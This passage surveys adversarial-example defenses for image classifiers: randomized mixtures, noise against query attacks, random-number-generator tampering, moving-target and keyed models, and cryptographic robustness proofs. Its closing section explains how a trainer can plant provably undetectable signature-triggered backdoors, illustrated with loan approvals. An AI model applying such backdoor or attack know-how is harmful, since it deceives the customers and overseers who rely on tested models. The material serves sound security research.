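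Fixed draws also make a defense easier to test. Lucas and colleagues suggest picking between one and six directions in the space of images and trying a grid of points along them. If the grid finds adversarial examples that gradient descent misses, the defense is probably hiding its gradients. They demonstrated this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defense that other researchers had already broken. Among images for which any of their searches found an adversarial example, the grid found one for 95% and a single run of gradient descent found one for 63%. On an undefended network, those figures were 98% and 92%. This comparison is much harder to interpret when the classifier's answers change from one query to the next.

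### Can a mixture beat every single classifier?

Game theory offers a better argument for randomness. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. A player who always shows heads will lose to anyone who notices, but flipping the coin reduces the losses to half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does. A defender might likewise choose at random between classifiers that are vulnerable to different perturbations.

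Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that for any single classifier, some mixture of two classifiers does better in the worst case. Their proof assumes an attacker who does not randomize and who incurs a small penalty, either for each input altered or for the size of the changes. To build the mixture, the defender works out the best attack on the original classifier and adds a second classifier suited to the attacked inputs.

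They illustrate the gain with a small example in which eight points lie close enough to the class boundary to attack. Adversarial training protects five points and exposes four others, leaving seven vulnerable. An equal mixture leaves two of the original attacks fully effective, makes the other six work half the time, and creates three new attacks that also work half the time. The expected number of successful attacks is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

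Pinot and colleagues then built a mixture of two classifiers for CIFAR-10. The first, used 80% of the time, was adversarially trained, and the second was trained on adversarial examples computed on the first. The mixture's accuracy under attack was 55%, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained classifier, and its clean accuracy was 80% instead of 83%. Their attack used the exact weights of the mixture and averaged over both classifiers, which looked like the right way to evaluate a randomized defense.

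Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this averaging can fail. Suppose an image has to move 0.9 units in one direction to fool the first classifier and 0.9 units in a perpendicular direction to fool the second, and the attacker can move it at most 1 unit in total. The average gradient points diagonally between the two directions, so following it moves the image about 0.71 units in each and fools neither classifier. Moving the image in only one of the two directions would fool one classifier and succeed half the time.

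Their attack goes through the classifiers one at a time, adjusting the perturbation to fool each one and keeping the change only if the mixture's average accuracy doesn't rise. On their own CIFAR-10 version of the mixture, robust accuracy was 61.1% under the averaging attack but 40.7% under theirs, below the 45.7% of the single adversarially trained network. The result was similar for all five network designs they tried. A mixture of three networks trained to have different weaknesses fell from 43.4% to 14.9%. For the two-classifier mixture, the best policy was to always use the first classifier.

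The theorem still stands, because it concerns ideal classifiers and a penalized attacker. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out when a mixture helps against an attacker who pays no penalty and knows everything except the random choice. If risk means the expected error rate under the best attack, then

$$\text{risk of the mixture} = \text{average risk of its members} - \text{average gap}.$$

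For each input, the gap is the share of members that the attacker could fool separately, minus the largest share that one perturbation can fool together. If two equally likely classifiers each have a weakness near an image but no perturbation fools both, the gap is one half. The mixture beats its best member only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk. Adding a fragile classifier to a robust one raises the average risk, so the mixture helps only if the average gap exceeds that increase. In one of the paper's examples, no linear classifier has a risk below 1/3, but an equal mixture of two has a risk of 1/4.

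With only two classes, however, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as the mixture. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the mixture outputs "yes", and consider the rule that outputs "yes" whenever $m(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. Against both the mixture and every such rule, the attacker does best by making $m(x)$ as small as possible when the correct label is "yes" and as large as possible when it is "no". The average risk over all thresholds between 0 and 1 therefore equals the mixture's risk, so at least one threshold does at least as well, and the defender can use it and publish everything.

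The argument doesn't carry over to three or more classes, where no single number ranks the attacker's options. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues conclude in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025) that randomization can be crucial in that case. Two other results also favor randomization. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that if both sides may randomize, there are always strategies from which neither can gain more than a tiny amount by switching. According to *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), a randomized mixture is never less robust than its worst member, while a classifier that averages its members' scores can be less robust than all of them.

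All these results measure the expected error on a single attempt, so repeated attempts undo much of the advantage. If an attack on a mixture works half the time, an attacker who submits the same image ten times has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Noise against query attacks

Randomness is more useful against attackers who don't have the weights, because noise can hide the small score differences that many query attacks rely on. If a slight change to the image moves a score by 0.001 and the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the attacker would have to repeat the comparison about 200 times just to bring the noise down to the size of the effect.

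In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues compared several such defenses. One adds noise to the input and another adds noise to the raw scores. A third, random logit scaling (Dashtbani and colleagues, 2026), multiplies all the raw scores by a random number between 0.5 and 10, which changes the reported confidence but never the top label.

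The team's own defense, gradient confusion, is not random. It computes how the scores respond to changes in the image, then alters the reported probabilities to steer the attacker away from the most damaging direction while keeping the top label the same. The table shows attack success on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with at most 1,000 queries per image. The Sign attack estimates only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative.

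| Defense | Square attack, limit per pixel | Square attack, limit on overall size | Sign attack, limit per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 87.8% | 99.0% |
| Noise on the input | 80.5% | 24.9% | 66.5% |
| Noise on the raw scores | 64.1% | 21.0% | 38.8% |
| Random logit scaling | 47.3% | 12.8% | 21.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 30.7% | 4.2% | 14.5% |

Random logit scaling cut the Sign attack's success rate by almost four-fifths without reducing clean accuracy. But 1,000 queries is a low limit, because many query attacks use thousands and noise mainly increases the number they need.

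Javeri and colleagues also tried attacks adapted to these defenses on an ImageNet vision transformer. When the Square attack averaged ten outputs for each input, it succeeded on 36.2% of images against random logit scaling and 24.0% against gradient confusion. Averaging is a poor test of gradient confusion, which has no randomness and returns the same output all ten times, so the attacker probably wastes queries. The ordinary Square attack had succeeded against gradient confusion on 33.8% of images, and a second adaptive attack, which reverses direction when progress stalls, succeeded on 30.1%. If the attacker can use whichever attack works best, gradient confusion's lead over random logit scaling on this network may be only a few percentage points.

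Neither adaptive attack was built specifically against gradient confusion, whose method is now public and has no key. Gradient confusion and random logit scaling do nothing against attacks that use only labels, such as the Boundary Attack, because they leave every label unchanged. Gradient confusion adds about 15% to the computing time. It also distorts the reported probabilities more than the noise defenses do, which matters to honest users who rely on those probabilities.

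### Who controls the random numbers?

Computers usually get random values from a pseudo-random generator, a public procedure that turns a starting value, the seed, into a sequence of numbers. Anyone who knows the generator's internal state can calculate the next draw. For a randomized defense, that state is the secret key, and an attacker who learns it can tailor a perturbation to the next draw instead of averaging over all possible draws.

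An attacker who can tamper with the generator doesn't need to predict anything. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked randomized smoothing this way. Besides a label, smoothing can return a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation should change the answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the most common label has probability $p_A$ under noise and the runner-up has $p_B$, the radius is

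$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.32. If tampered noise makes the classifier look more consistent, so that the probabilities appear to be 0.99 and 0.01, the reported radius rises to 0.58. The classifier is no more robust than before, but its operator will trust it more.

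The three researchers modified the default random number generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library. The generator produces 64-bit integers, and NumPy converts each one into a value from a bell curve. Eight bits choose a slice of the curve, one sets the sign, and the other 55 set the position within the slice. One attack flips the sign bit to make some negative values positive. Another sometimes changes the eight slice bits to make the noise smaller than it should be.

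In tests on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the crudest sign attack, which made all the noise positive, multiplied the radius by as much as 81 and increased it by more than half for 28% of the images whose label stayed the same. The settings that were hardest to detect multiplied the radius by up to 18 for the sign attack and 6 for the slice attack, and increased it by more than half for 9% and 7% of those images, respectively. None of the tampered generators changed the classifier's accuracy enough to raise suspicion.

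The US standards agency NIST publishes tests for random-number generators. Three of them detected every tampered generator when given a million bits. These tests accept samples as short as 100 bits, but they detected the subtlest attacks only in samples longer than about 100,000 bits. A separate test of whether 5,000 values followed a bell curve detected the subtlest sign attack but missed the subtlest slice attack.

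Such tampering requires access to the victim's software, hardware or cloud service, but it has happened in cryptography. The US National Security Agency got a generator with a hidden weakness into an official standard, and the security company RSA made it the default in one of its software libraries. Dahiya and colleagues argue that a generator good enough for cryptography may still be unsafe for machine learning, because an attacker can interfere with the later step that shapes its output into a bell curve. Cryptographers can use a slow, carefully protected generator because they rarely create keys. A smoothed classifier may need 100,000 noisy copies of one image to certify a large radius, and each copy needs a separate noise value for every pixel. Running the NIST randomness tests alone takes hours.

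## Does switching between models, or giving each copy its own, help?

A moving-target defense changes the model itself between queries, on a schedule, or from one product to the next, whereas most randomized defenses keep one set of weights and change only the noise or resizing applied to each input. The idea comes from network security, where computers change their addresses or rearrange their memory so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. For classifiers, the claim is that an attack prepared on one model should fail on the next.

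How much switching between models helps depends on how well adversarial examples transfer between them. Switching would achieve nothing if the examples always transferred, but it would stop an attacker who couldn't predict the next model if they never did. Real models fall between these extremes, and a well-prepared attacker can make examples that transfer much more often.

### Switching as a game

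Roy, Chhabra and colleagues (2019), in *A Moving Target Defense against Adversarial Machine Learning*, treated switching as a game in which the defender moves first. The defender announces how often it will use each classifier, and the attacker then picks the best attack against that mixture. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle because the policy is public and only the next classifier drawn is secret.

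A small example shows what the defender can gain. Suppose there are two models and two attacks, with these success rates:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 90% | 40% |
| Attack 2 | 30% | 90% |

A defender who always uses the same model loses 90% of the time, since the attacker picks the matching attack. If the defender uses A with probability $p$, the two attacks succeed with probabilities

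$$0.9p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.5p \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3p + 0.9(1-p) = 0.9 - 0.6p.$$

The first rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the defender does best where they are equal, at $p = 5/11$. Both attacks then succeed about 63% of the time. Announcing the 5/11 doesn't hurt the defender, because both attacks work equally well at that point.

If the attacker also has a third attack that fools each model 80% of the time, its success rate is the same whatever $p$ is. The value of the game then rises from 63% to 80%, and switching lowers the attacker's success rate by 10 percentage points instead of 27. The defender's gain therefore depends on no single attack working well against both models.

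Roy and colleagues assumed that every classifier has an attack that reduces its accuracy to zero, and that switching carries a penalty. If the penalty exceeds the accuracy that the other classifiers would keep under a transferred attack, the defender should not switch. In simulations with three classifiers, a small switching penalty and attacks that transferred poorly, the defender kept up to 50% accuracy instead of zero. Adding more classifiers brought smaller and smaller gains.

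They also reported about 50% on handwritten digits, using a support vector machine, a logistic regression and a neural network. Their transfer figures make this hard to explain. If those figures are success rates, as they appear to be, the attack built for the logistic regression also fooled the support vector machine 93% of the time and the neural network 86% of the time. An attacker who always used it would hold the defender's accuracy to about 14% at best, however the defender switched. This attack corresponds to the third attack in the example above, though it wasn't designed to fool all three models.

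### New models after the sale

In a game like this, the attacker knows every model that the defender might use. Song, Yan and Tan (2019) tried to prevent this in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*. They considered cars that read road signs. A manufacturer normally installs the same network in every car, so an attacker can buy one car, extract the network and use it to attack all the others.

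In their design, each car makes its own models after it leaves the factory. It adds random noise to all the weights of the factory network, then retrains the network on the original training data until its accuracy recovers. Retraining takes 11 to 18 passes through the data, compared with 22 to 44 for training from scratch. A small computer board of the kind used in vehicles made 20 road-sign models in about 45 minutes, so an electric car could do the work while charging overnight.

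All 20 models then vote on each sign. If they disagree too much, the system treats the image as a possible attack and can ask the driver. To save time, it can start with three models and run more only if those three disagree.

Song and colleagues assumed that attackers have the factory network, the training data and the full procedure, but not the random numbers. Adversarial examples computed on the factory network fooled a newly trained network only 7% to 17% of the time. The voting system gave the right answer for 98% of these examples on both CIFAR-10 and road signs. Extracting the new models from a particular car would require physical access, and they argue that someone with that access could sabotage the car instead.

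But an attacker who knows the procedure can also follow it. Song and colleagues called their models only "quasi-secret" for this reason, and two years later they tested the obvious attack in *DeepMTD* (2021). The attacker makes 20 retrained copies of the factory network and looks for one small perturbation that fools many of them:

$$\min_{x'}\ D(x, x') + c\sum_{k=1}^{20} L_k(x'),$$

where $L_k$ is small when the $k$-th copy gives the wrong label that the attacker wants, and $c$ balances success against the size of the change. The attacker's copies differ from the car's, but they come from the same distribution. The table shows how often the examples fooled a new model that the attacker had never seen.

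| Images | Computed on the factory network | Computed on 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 7% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17% | 52% |
| Road signs | 7% | 51% |

With thresholds set so that about 2% of clean road signs raised a false alarm, the complete system stopped 98.9% of the first kind of attack and 72% of the second. Even that may be too optimistic, because Song and colleagues generally used the attack's lowest confidence setting, which produces the smallest perturbations. Their earlier tests had shown that larger perturbations transfer better.

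When the car trained its models from scratch, the defense recovered to 99%, with false alarms on 4% of clean signs, which the driver would have to check. Training from scratch takes up to four times as long. The comparison also favors the defender, because the attacker in the paper still worked from retrained copies of the factory network. An attacker who also trained from scratch would have better stand-ins for the car's models.

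### A pool that expires

*Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) is a moving-target defense in which a server holds a pool of ten models. The server makes them by adding noise to the weights of a base model and retraining each copy on differently shifted or rotated images. Some of the ten also get adversarial training. For each query, the server returns the answer of the most confident model. After a fixed number of queries, 1,000 in the tests, it replaces the whole pool.

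The table compares the pool's accuracy with that of a single adversarially trained model. Of the attacks listed, only SPSA queried the pool directly.

| Attack | Digits, single model | Digits, pool | CIFAR-10, single model | CIFAR-10, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.17% | 99.04% | 75.37% | 82.65% |
| Single gradient step | 42.38% | 71.43% | 36.62% | 38.78% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.00% | 97.75% | 1.34% | 40.91% |
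| SPSA | 59.43% | 97.77% | 59.08% | 62.83% |

The pool's clean accuracy is an advantage, since adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. The largest gains in the table are less convincing. Amich and Eshete call the two gradient attacks white-box, but their attacker had only the base model's weights, not the pool's, so these were transfer attacks against the pool. None of their five attacks used a copy of the pool made with the published recipe, the test that greatly weakened the road-sign defense.

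They tested whether changing the pool helps by sending the SPSA examples that had fooled the first pool to the next four pools. About 87% of the examples stopped working on digits, but only about 21% did on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result may be partly due to the attack budget, which let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual limit for such images.

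Choosing the most confident model for each image introduces a weakness. Between replacements, that model is always the same for a given image, so the pool acts as a single fixed classifier. An attacker also needs to make only one model wrong and very confident, rather than fool most of them.

The server also can't change the pool very quickly, because in the long run it can't discard pools faster than it makes them. If a new pool took ten hours to train and the service answered ten queries a second, each pool would have to last for 360,000 queries. The Square attack needed at most 2,000 queries per image to defeat AprilPyone and Kiya's keyed classifier.

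### Why attacks survive the switch

*Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) presents a simulator in which an attacker and a defender take turns. In the main experiment, the defender answered each query with a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 model. The attacker received that model's gradient, took one small step, and tried again without knowing which model would answer next. The attacker won as soon as any model gave a wrong label. Each game lasted at most 20 rounds, with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

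| Models in rotation | Average rounds until the attacker won |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 2.2–2.4 |
| Three ordinary networks | 4.6 |
| Two ordinary and one adversarially trained | 5.4–5.7 |
| One ordinary and two adversarially trained | 6.8–6.9 |
| One adversarially trained network | 8.1–8.5 |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 9.7 |

Rotating three adversarially trained networks helped the defender hold out for little more than one extra round on average, a difference within the experiment's margin of error. Adding an ordinary network to the rotation weakened the defense, because the attacker only had to wait for the weakest model's turn. Using different network designs made almost no difference. The averages include only games the attacker won, so they somewhat understate how long the stronger defenses lasted.

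Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to shared gradients. If two models' gradients point in nearly the same direction, a step computed on one also makes progress against the other, so switching between them hardly disrupts the attack. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for random directions in a space with as many dimensions as that of images. They found similarities of 0.84 to 0.96 between two quite different networks.

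The explanation is plausible, but these measurements support it only weakly. Each setting used a single image, and the paper describes the measured quantity as gradient similarity in one place and perturbation similarity in another. Perturbations that built up over the same earlier steps would be similar even if the latest gradients were not.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest training the models to have different gradients, which may help against an attacker who follows whichever gradient the system returns. But Dbouk and Shanbhag studied a random mixture of networks trained to have different weaknesses, and found that an attack that deals with the networks one at a time can still do far more damage than the usual test shows.

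The problem extends beyond images. In 2023, Aqib Rashid and Jose Such tested several moving-target defenses on malware detectors for Android and Windows. Transfer attacks and query attacks both evaded the detectors at high rates. Rashid and Such also showed that an attacker can probe such a system to learn its settings and how it makes predictions.

### Random groups of keyed models

A defender can combine switching with secret keys, as Iijima and colleagues did with four keyed vision transformers. For each query, they averaged the scores of either three randomly chosen models or all four. Under the Square attack, this random selection raised accuracy from 1.54% to 76.50% on CIFAR-10, and from 7.37% to 67.01% on ImageNet. With five models instead of four, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 80.08%.

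The paper also reports 76.29% for AutoAttack as a whole. It doesn't name the version of AutoAttack, but the four attacks it lists, three based on gradients and the Square attack, are those in the standard version. AutoAttack has a separate version for randomized defenses that averages its gradients over repeated draws, but the paper doesn't mention the attacker averaging over draws.

The three gradient attacks, which lacked the keys, did not reduce accuracy, which was between 98.22% and 98.33% under attack and 98.20% on clean images. The paper compares its result with the best entries on a public leaderboard, which reached 71.07%, but those models use no secret keys and were tested against attackers who knew everything about them.

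Everything therefore depends on the Square attack, and the random selection that disrupted it is easy to undo. There are only four ways to choose three models out of four and one way to choose all four, so any image has just five possible sets of scores. An attacker who sends the same image a few dozen times will normally see all five. Let $A$ be the average score of all four models and $B_i$ the average when model $i$ is left out. Then the score of model $i$ alone is

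$$s_i = 4A - 3B_i.$$

If one model gives "cat" a score of 0.9 and the other three give it 0.5, then $A = 0.6$ and the average without the first model is 0.5, so the formula returns $2.4 - 1.5 = 0.9$. This requires the exact scores, but the Square attack already uses scores.

A simpler attack is to send each query many times and average the answers. Over many draws, the average score of three randomly chosen models approaches the average of all four, so the attacker is in effect attacking the ensemble without random selection, which fell to 1.54%. An example that fools the full average may not fool every group of three, and the repetition multiplies the number of queries. Still, the 76.50% was measured against an attacker who sends each query only once.

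Iijima and colleagues also tested what happens when keys leak. A gradient attack left accuracy at 95.65% when the attacker knew one of the four keys, but reduced it to 27.86% with two and 0.26% with all four, even though the random selection was still running. Splitting the secret into four protects against the leak of one key. If the same server stores all four, however, a thief is likely to take them together.

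### A different key for each product

Some defenders only need to stop one successful attack from working everywhere. *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a company that sells security cameras to banks and a cheaper range to households. An attacker can't experiment on a camera in a bank vault, but can buy the cheap one and practice on it. If both contain the same network, whatever fools one will fool the other.

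They propose giving each product line a different key, and cite Kerckhoffs in support. One part of the key sets random scaling factors inside the network, to make differently keyed networks learn different weights. The other part is a polynomial that limits each activation $x$. As in their earlier Taboo Trap, an activation that breaks the limit sets off an alarm.

One of their keys is $2x^2 + 3x + 5 < 6$ and another is $0.1x^2 - x + 2 < 3$. Since activations can't be negative here, the first means that $x$ must stay below about 0.28, and the second that it must stay below about 10.9. A third key, $2x^2 + 4x + 5 < 6$, gives a limit of about 0.22. It looks different from the first but has almost the same effect, and attacks transferred almost perfectly between the two in one direction. Counting polynomials therefore greatly overstates the number of useful keys.

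With the first two keys on a larger CIFAR-10 network, the results depended on the attack. Carlini and Wagner's attack made large changes and cut the second network's accuracy to about 21%, but set off the alarm 95.5% of the time. Projected gradient descent made much smaller changes. It cut the accuracy of the attacker's own network to 7% and that of the second network from 94% to 61%, and the alarm caught only 0.3% of the examples. In the camera story, an attack perfected at home would still fool the bank's camera on about a third of the images it normally gets right, almost always without setting off the alarm. The bank is much better off than if it shared a network with the cheap camera, but using a different key falls far short of blocking transfer.

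Using different keys may also let a company tell which product line an attacker used, because adversarial examples carry traces of the model on which the attacker computed them. With four possible keys, Shumailov and colleagues identified the right one for 72% of simple one-step attacks and for 40% when they mixed several kinds of attack, compared with 25% for guessing. Makers of pay-TV smartcards have long used separate families of cards so that a break in one doesn't compromise the others. The researchers suggest doing the same here, with one key for each bank and perhaps several dozen for the mass market. They consider a separate key for every cheap device impractical, since each key requires training another network.

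### After a leak

A thief can still use a stolen model as a surrogate after the company replaces it. *Post-breach Recovery* (2022), by Shawn Shan and others from the team behind the trapdoors, proposes a remedy called Neo. Neo trains each version of a model with extra hidden data, so that the versions differ slightly in how they separate the classes. After a leak, the company deploys a new version and keeps the stolen one to help detect attacks.

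An adversarial example computed on the stolen version tends to fit that version too closely, so it fools the stolen version more thoroughly than the new one. The two versions respond similarly to ordinary images. Neo compares their outputs and rejects inputs for which the difference is unusually large. Shan and colleagues found that a company could recover from 7 to 10 successive leaks before the protection became too weak, and from slightly fewer when attackers adapted to the filter.

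The filter works only for leaks the company knows about, because the company has to know which versions to compare. It also addresses only attacks prepared on stolen weights. If an attacker queries the new version directly, there is no reason to expect the resulting examples to fit the old version better.

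## Can a key give provable protection?

So far, the evidence that keyed image classifiers are secure consists of failed attacks, and later attacks broke several of them. Cryptographers try to prove that any successful attack, including one nobody has thought of yet, would have a consequence that experts consider very unlikely. Such proofs exist for some classifiers, but none covers ordinary photographs from unknown sources. They cover inputs that arrive with a signature, or tasks that theorists invented for such proofs.

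### What a proof means in cryptography

A cryptographic proof is usually a reduction. It shows how to turn any attacker that can break the system into a program that solves a problem experts believe is hard, such as factoring large numbers. If nobody can solve the problem in a reasonable time, nobody can break the system in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" normally means polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. The attacker's chance of success must also be negligible, which means it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the key length. The proof depends on the assumption that the problem is hard, but many people have tried to solve that problem, whereas often only the designers of a new defense have tested it.

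The keyed classifiers that researchers have tested on images have no reduction of this kind. Nobody proved that an attacker must find the key to break block-wise shuffling, and the Parametric Bypass Approximation attack succeeded without it. Rusu and colleagues concluded that using cryptographic principles in a design is not enough on its own to prevent efficient attacks.

Randomized smoothing comes with a different kind of proof and needs no key. It certifies a radius around an input within which no adversarial examples exist, so extra computing power wouldn't help an attacker there. A keyed defense leaves the adversarial examples in place, so its designers would have to prove that these examples are too hard to find.

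### A camera that authenticates its images

The simplest keyed defense with a sound proof leaves the classifier alone and checks where the image came from. Suppose a trusted camera and a classifier share a secret 128-bit key $K$. For each image $x$, the camera uses a message authentication code, a standard cryptographic tool, to compute a short tag $\tau = \text{MAC}_K(x)$. It sends the image and the tag together. The receiving system recomputes the tag and passes the image to an ordinary classifier $h$ only if the two match:

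$$f_K(x, \tau) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } \tau = \text{MAC}_K(x), \\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If an attacker changes one pixel from 200 to 201, the old tag is almost certainly wrong for the new image, and the attacker can't compute the right one without the key. A blind guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. If $h$ misclassifies 5% of natural images and the attacker makes $g$ guesses, the error rate under attack is at most

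$$0.05 + \frac{g}{2^{128}} + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that the attacker breaks the authentication code by some cleverer method than guessing. As in the security game, rejecting an altered image counts as a success for the defender. The reduction is short, because an altered image that gets through carries a valid tag that the camera never issued, and that is exactly what it means to break the code.

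This key does everything a scrambling key was supposed to do. The weights of $h$ can be public, queries reveal nothing useful about $K$, and replacing $K$ requires no retraining. The check also detects changes of any size, so the perturbation budget doesn't matter. If the camera uses a digital signature instead of a shared key, it signs with a private key and the classifier checks with a public one, so a thief who copies the classifier still can't sign images.

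But the guarantee covers only the path from the camera to the classifier. If someone puts a misleading sticker on a stop sign, the camera will authenticate the picture of the altered sign. An attacker could also hold a printed adversarial image in front of the lens, or extract the key from a camera they own. Services that accept files from strangers, such as malware scanners and photo-sharing sites, have no trusted camera. Legitimate compression or cropping also invalidates the tag. An attacker can force a rejection by altering a single pixel, which is a problem for a car that still has to react to the sign.

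### A learning task with provable robustness

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, asked more generally whether there is any learning task for which a classifier has adversarial examples that no polynomial-time attacker can find. They built such a task by attaching signatures to the inputs of an ordinary one.

Their first attempt resembled the trusted camera and used one secret signing key for all the data. It didn't fit the usual theory of learning, in which a learner sees only examples, because the learner would also need the verification key. If the theory allowed such extra information, someone could hand the learner a robust classifier. The scheme also meant that nobody without the signing key could produce new examples.

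In the final construction, every example therefore gets its own keys. Whoever generates an example does the following:

1. Draw an ordinary input $x$ with its label $y$.
2. Generate a new private signing key and the matching public verification key.
3. Sign $x$ with the private key, which nobody needs afterwards.
4. Encode the verification key with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover the key even if someone flips many of its bits.
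5. Publish $x$, the signature and the encoded verification key as the new input, still with the label $y$.

The classifier decodes the verification key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it returns $h(x)$, where $h$ is an ordinary classifier that has adversarial examples. Otherwise, it rejects the input. The classifier contains no secret, so the attacker may know everything about it.

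Suppose the attacker can flip up to 1,000 bits, the signature has 512 bits, and the code can correct up to 1,000 flipped bits. If flipping five bits of $x$ fools $h$, an adversarial example for the whole system exists within 517 flips, with five in $x$ and up to 512 in the signature. That is well within the attacker's limit, but finding the example requires forging a signature. The attacker could avoid forgery by swapping in a verification key whose private key they know, but that takes more than 1,000 flips. Changing only the signature doesn't help, because the classifier still receives the same $x$.

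Garg and colleagues prove that if $h$ has an error rate of $\alpha$ on natural inputs, no polynomial-time attacker can raise the new classifier's error rate more than negligibly above $\alpha$. An attacker with unlimited computing power can try every signature, so it does at least as well as it would against $h$ alone.

The task is artificial because the signature provides all the protection and photographs don't come with signatures. The protection also depends on the bit budget, because nobody vouches for the verification key. An attacker who could replace the whole attachment could generate new keys, sign an altered image and pass the check. The trusted camera avoids this because the classifier knows in advance which key to trust.

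A second construction covers classifiers that can't reject inputs, but its task is even further from ordinary ones because the classifier only checks signatures. Inputs labeled 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, inputs labeled 0 carry many copies of an invalid one, and the classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires forging a signature, while turning a 1 into a 0 requires damaging every copy, which exceeds the attacker's budget. A polynomial-time attacker almost never succeeds, but one with unlimited computation can push the error rate to one half.

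Garg and colleagues also proved a result in the other direction. Suppose that attackers with unlimited computing power can do noticeably more damage to a classifier than polynomial-time attackers can, and that new examples are easy to generate. Anyone can then train the classifier, draw a test input and write a logical formula whose solutions are the adversarial examples for that input. Combining many such formulas gives puzzles that almost always have solutions, but no efficient program can find them. Such puzzles can exist only if P ≠ NP, so proving this kind of robustness without any assumption would also settle a Millennium Prize problem. Designers of hardness-based defenses therefore have to assume that some problem is hard, as cryptographers do.

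### When the robust classifier needs the key

In Garg and colleagues' task, anyone can build the robust classifier. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, constructed tasks in which only someone with a key can. One of them uses a pseudorandom function $F_k$, which turns an input into a bit that looks random to anyone without the key $k$. The two classes are

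$$D_0 = \big(0,\ \text{Encode}(x, F_k(x))\big), \qquad D_1 = \big(1,\ \text{Encode}(x, 1 - F_k(x))\big),$$

where $x$ is random and Encode is an error-correcting code.

An ordinary learner quickly learns that the first bit reveals the class, and classifies every clean example correctly. An attacker then sets that bit to 0 on every input. To recover the class, the classifier now has to tell $F_k(x)$ from its opposite, and without the key no efficient learner can do much better than guessing. A classifier that has $k$ decodes the rest of the input, computes $F_k(x)$ and compares the result with the decoded value. It tolerates changes to up to an eighth of the bits.

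Unlike the key in a keyed defense, $k$ doesn't help an attacker who learns it, because the code still corrects the altered bits. Publishing $k$ would just let everyone else build the robust classifier too. The task shows that robustness can depend on information that no efficient learner can extract from the data.

Degwekar and colleagues doubt that recognizing images is like this. They prove that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, in their sense, yields a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse and is a basic ingredient of cryptography. They would find it very surprising if classifying images produced one. They suggest, optimistically, that robust classifiers for natural tasks are learnable and that researchers haven't found the right algorithm yet. If so, better training could make image classifiers robust without a key. Their proof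 supports less than this, however, because it counts a task as hard only if a single attacker reduces every efficient learner to guessing.

### Keys that hide a backdoor

The same tools can protect an attacker's secret. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor and keeps the key. With the key, it can slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

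Their first construction works on any classifier. The company adds a component that treats part of each input as a signature on the rest and changes the answer if the signature is valid. The network contains only the public verification key, while the company keeps the signing key. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the bank sees no loss of accuracy. Even if the bank could query both the original and the altered classifier, it couldn't feasibly find an input where they differ. Someone who has seen many doctored applications still can't make a new one.

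This backdoor is almost Garg and colleagues' construction with the roles reversed, since a valid signature triggers a wrong answer instead of letting the input through. It follows Kerckhoffs's principle closely and has the proof that the keyed image defenses lack. The attacker's job is easier than the defender's because whoever trains the model decides which inputs will trigger the backdoor and can require a signature on them, whereas a defender has to classify whatever arrives.

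Someone who can only query the network can't detect the signature backdoor, but someone who can look inside can find the signature check in its code. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors for two simple kinds of network based on random features. The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Assuming certain well-studied problems are hard, no efficient test can tell the backdoored network from an honest one, even with all the weights and the training data.

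These results limit what anyone can learn by testing a finished model. Suppose a training method always produces a perfectly robust classifier but admits an undetectable backdoor. A dishonest trainer could then deliver a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test would distinguish it from the robust one.

A customer could instead check the training itself and supply the random numbers, but checking takes a lot of work and doesn't help if the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise. The signature version of the backdoor can survive further training. Adding noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the noise is large enough, but a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it.

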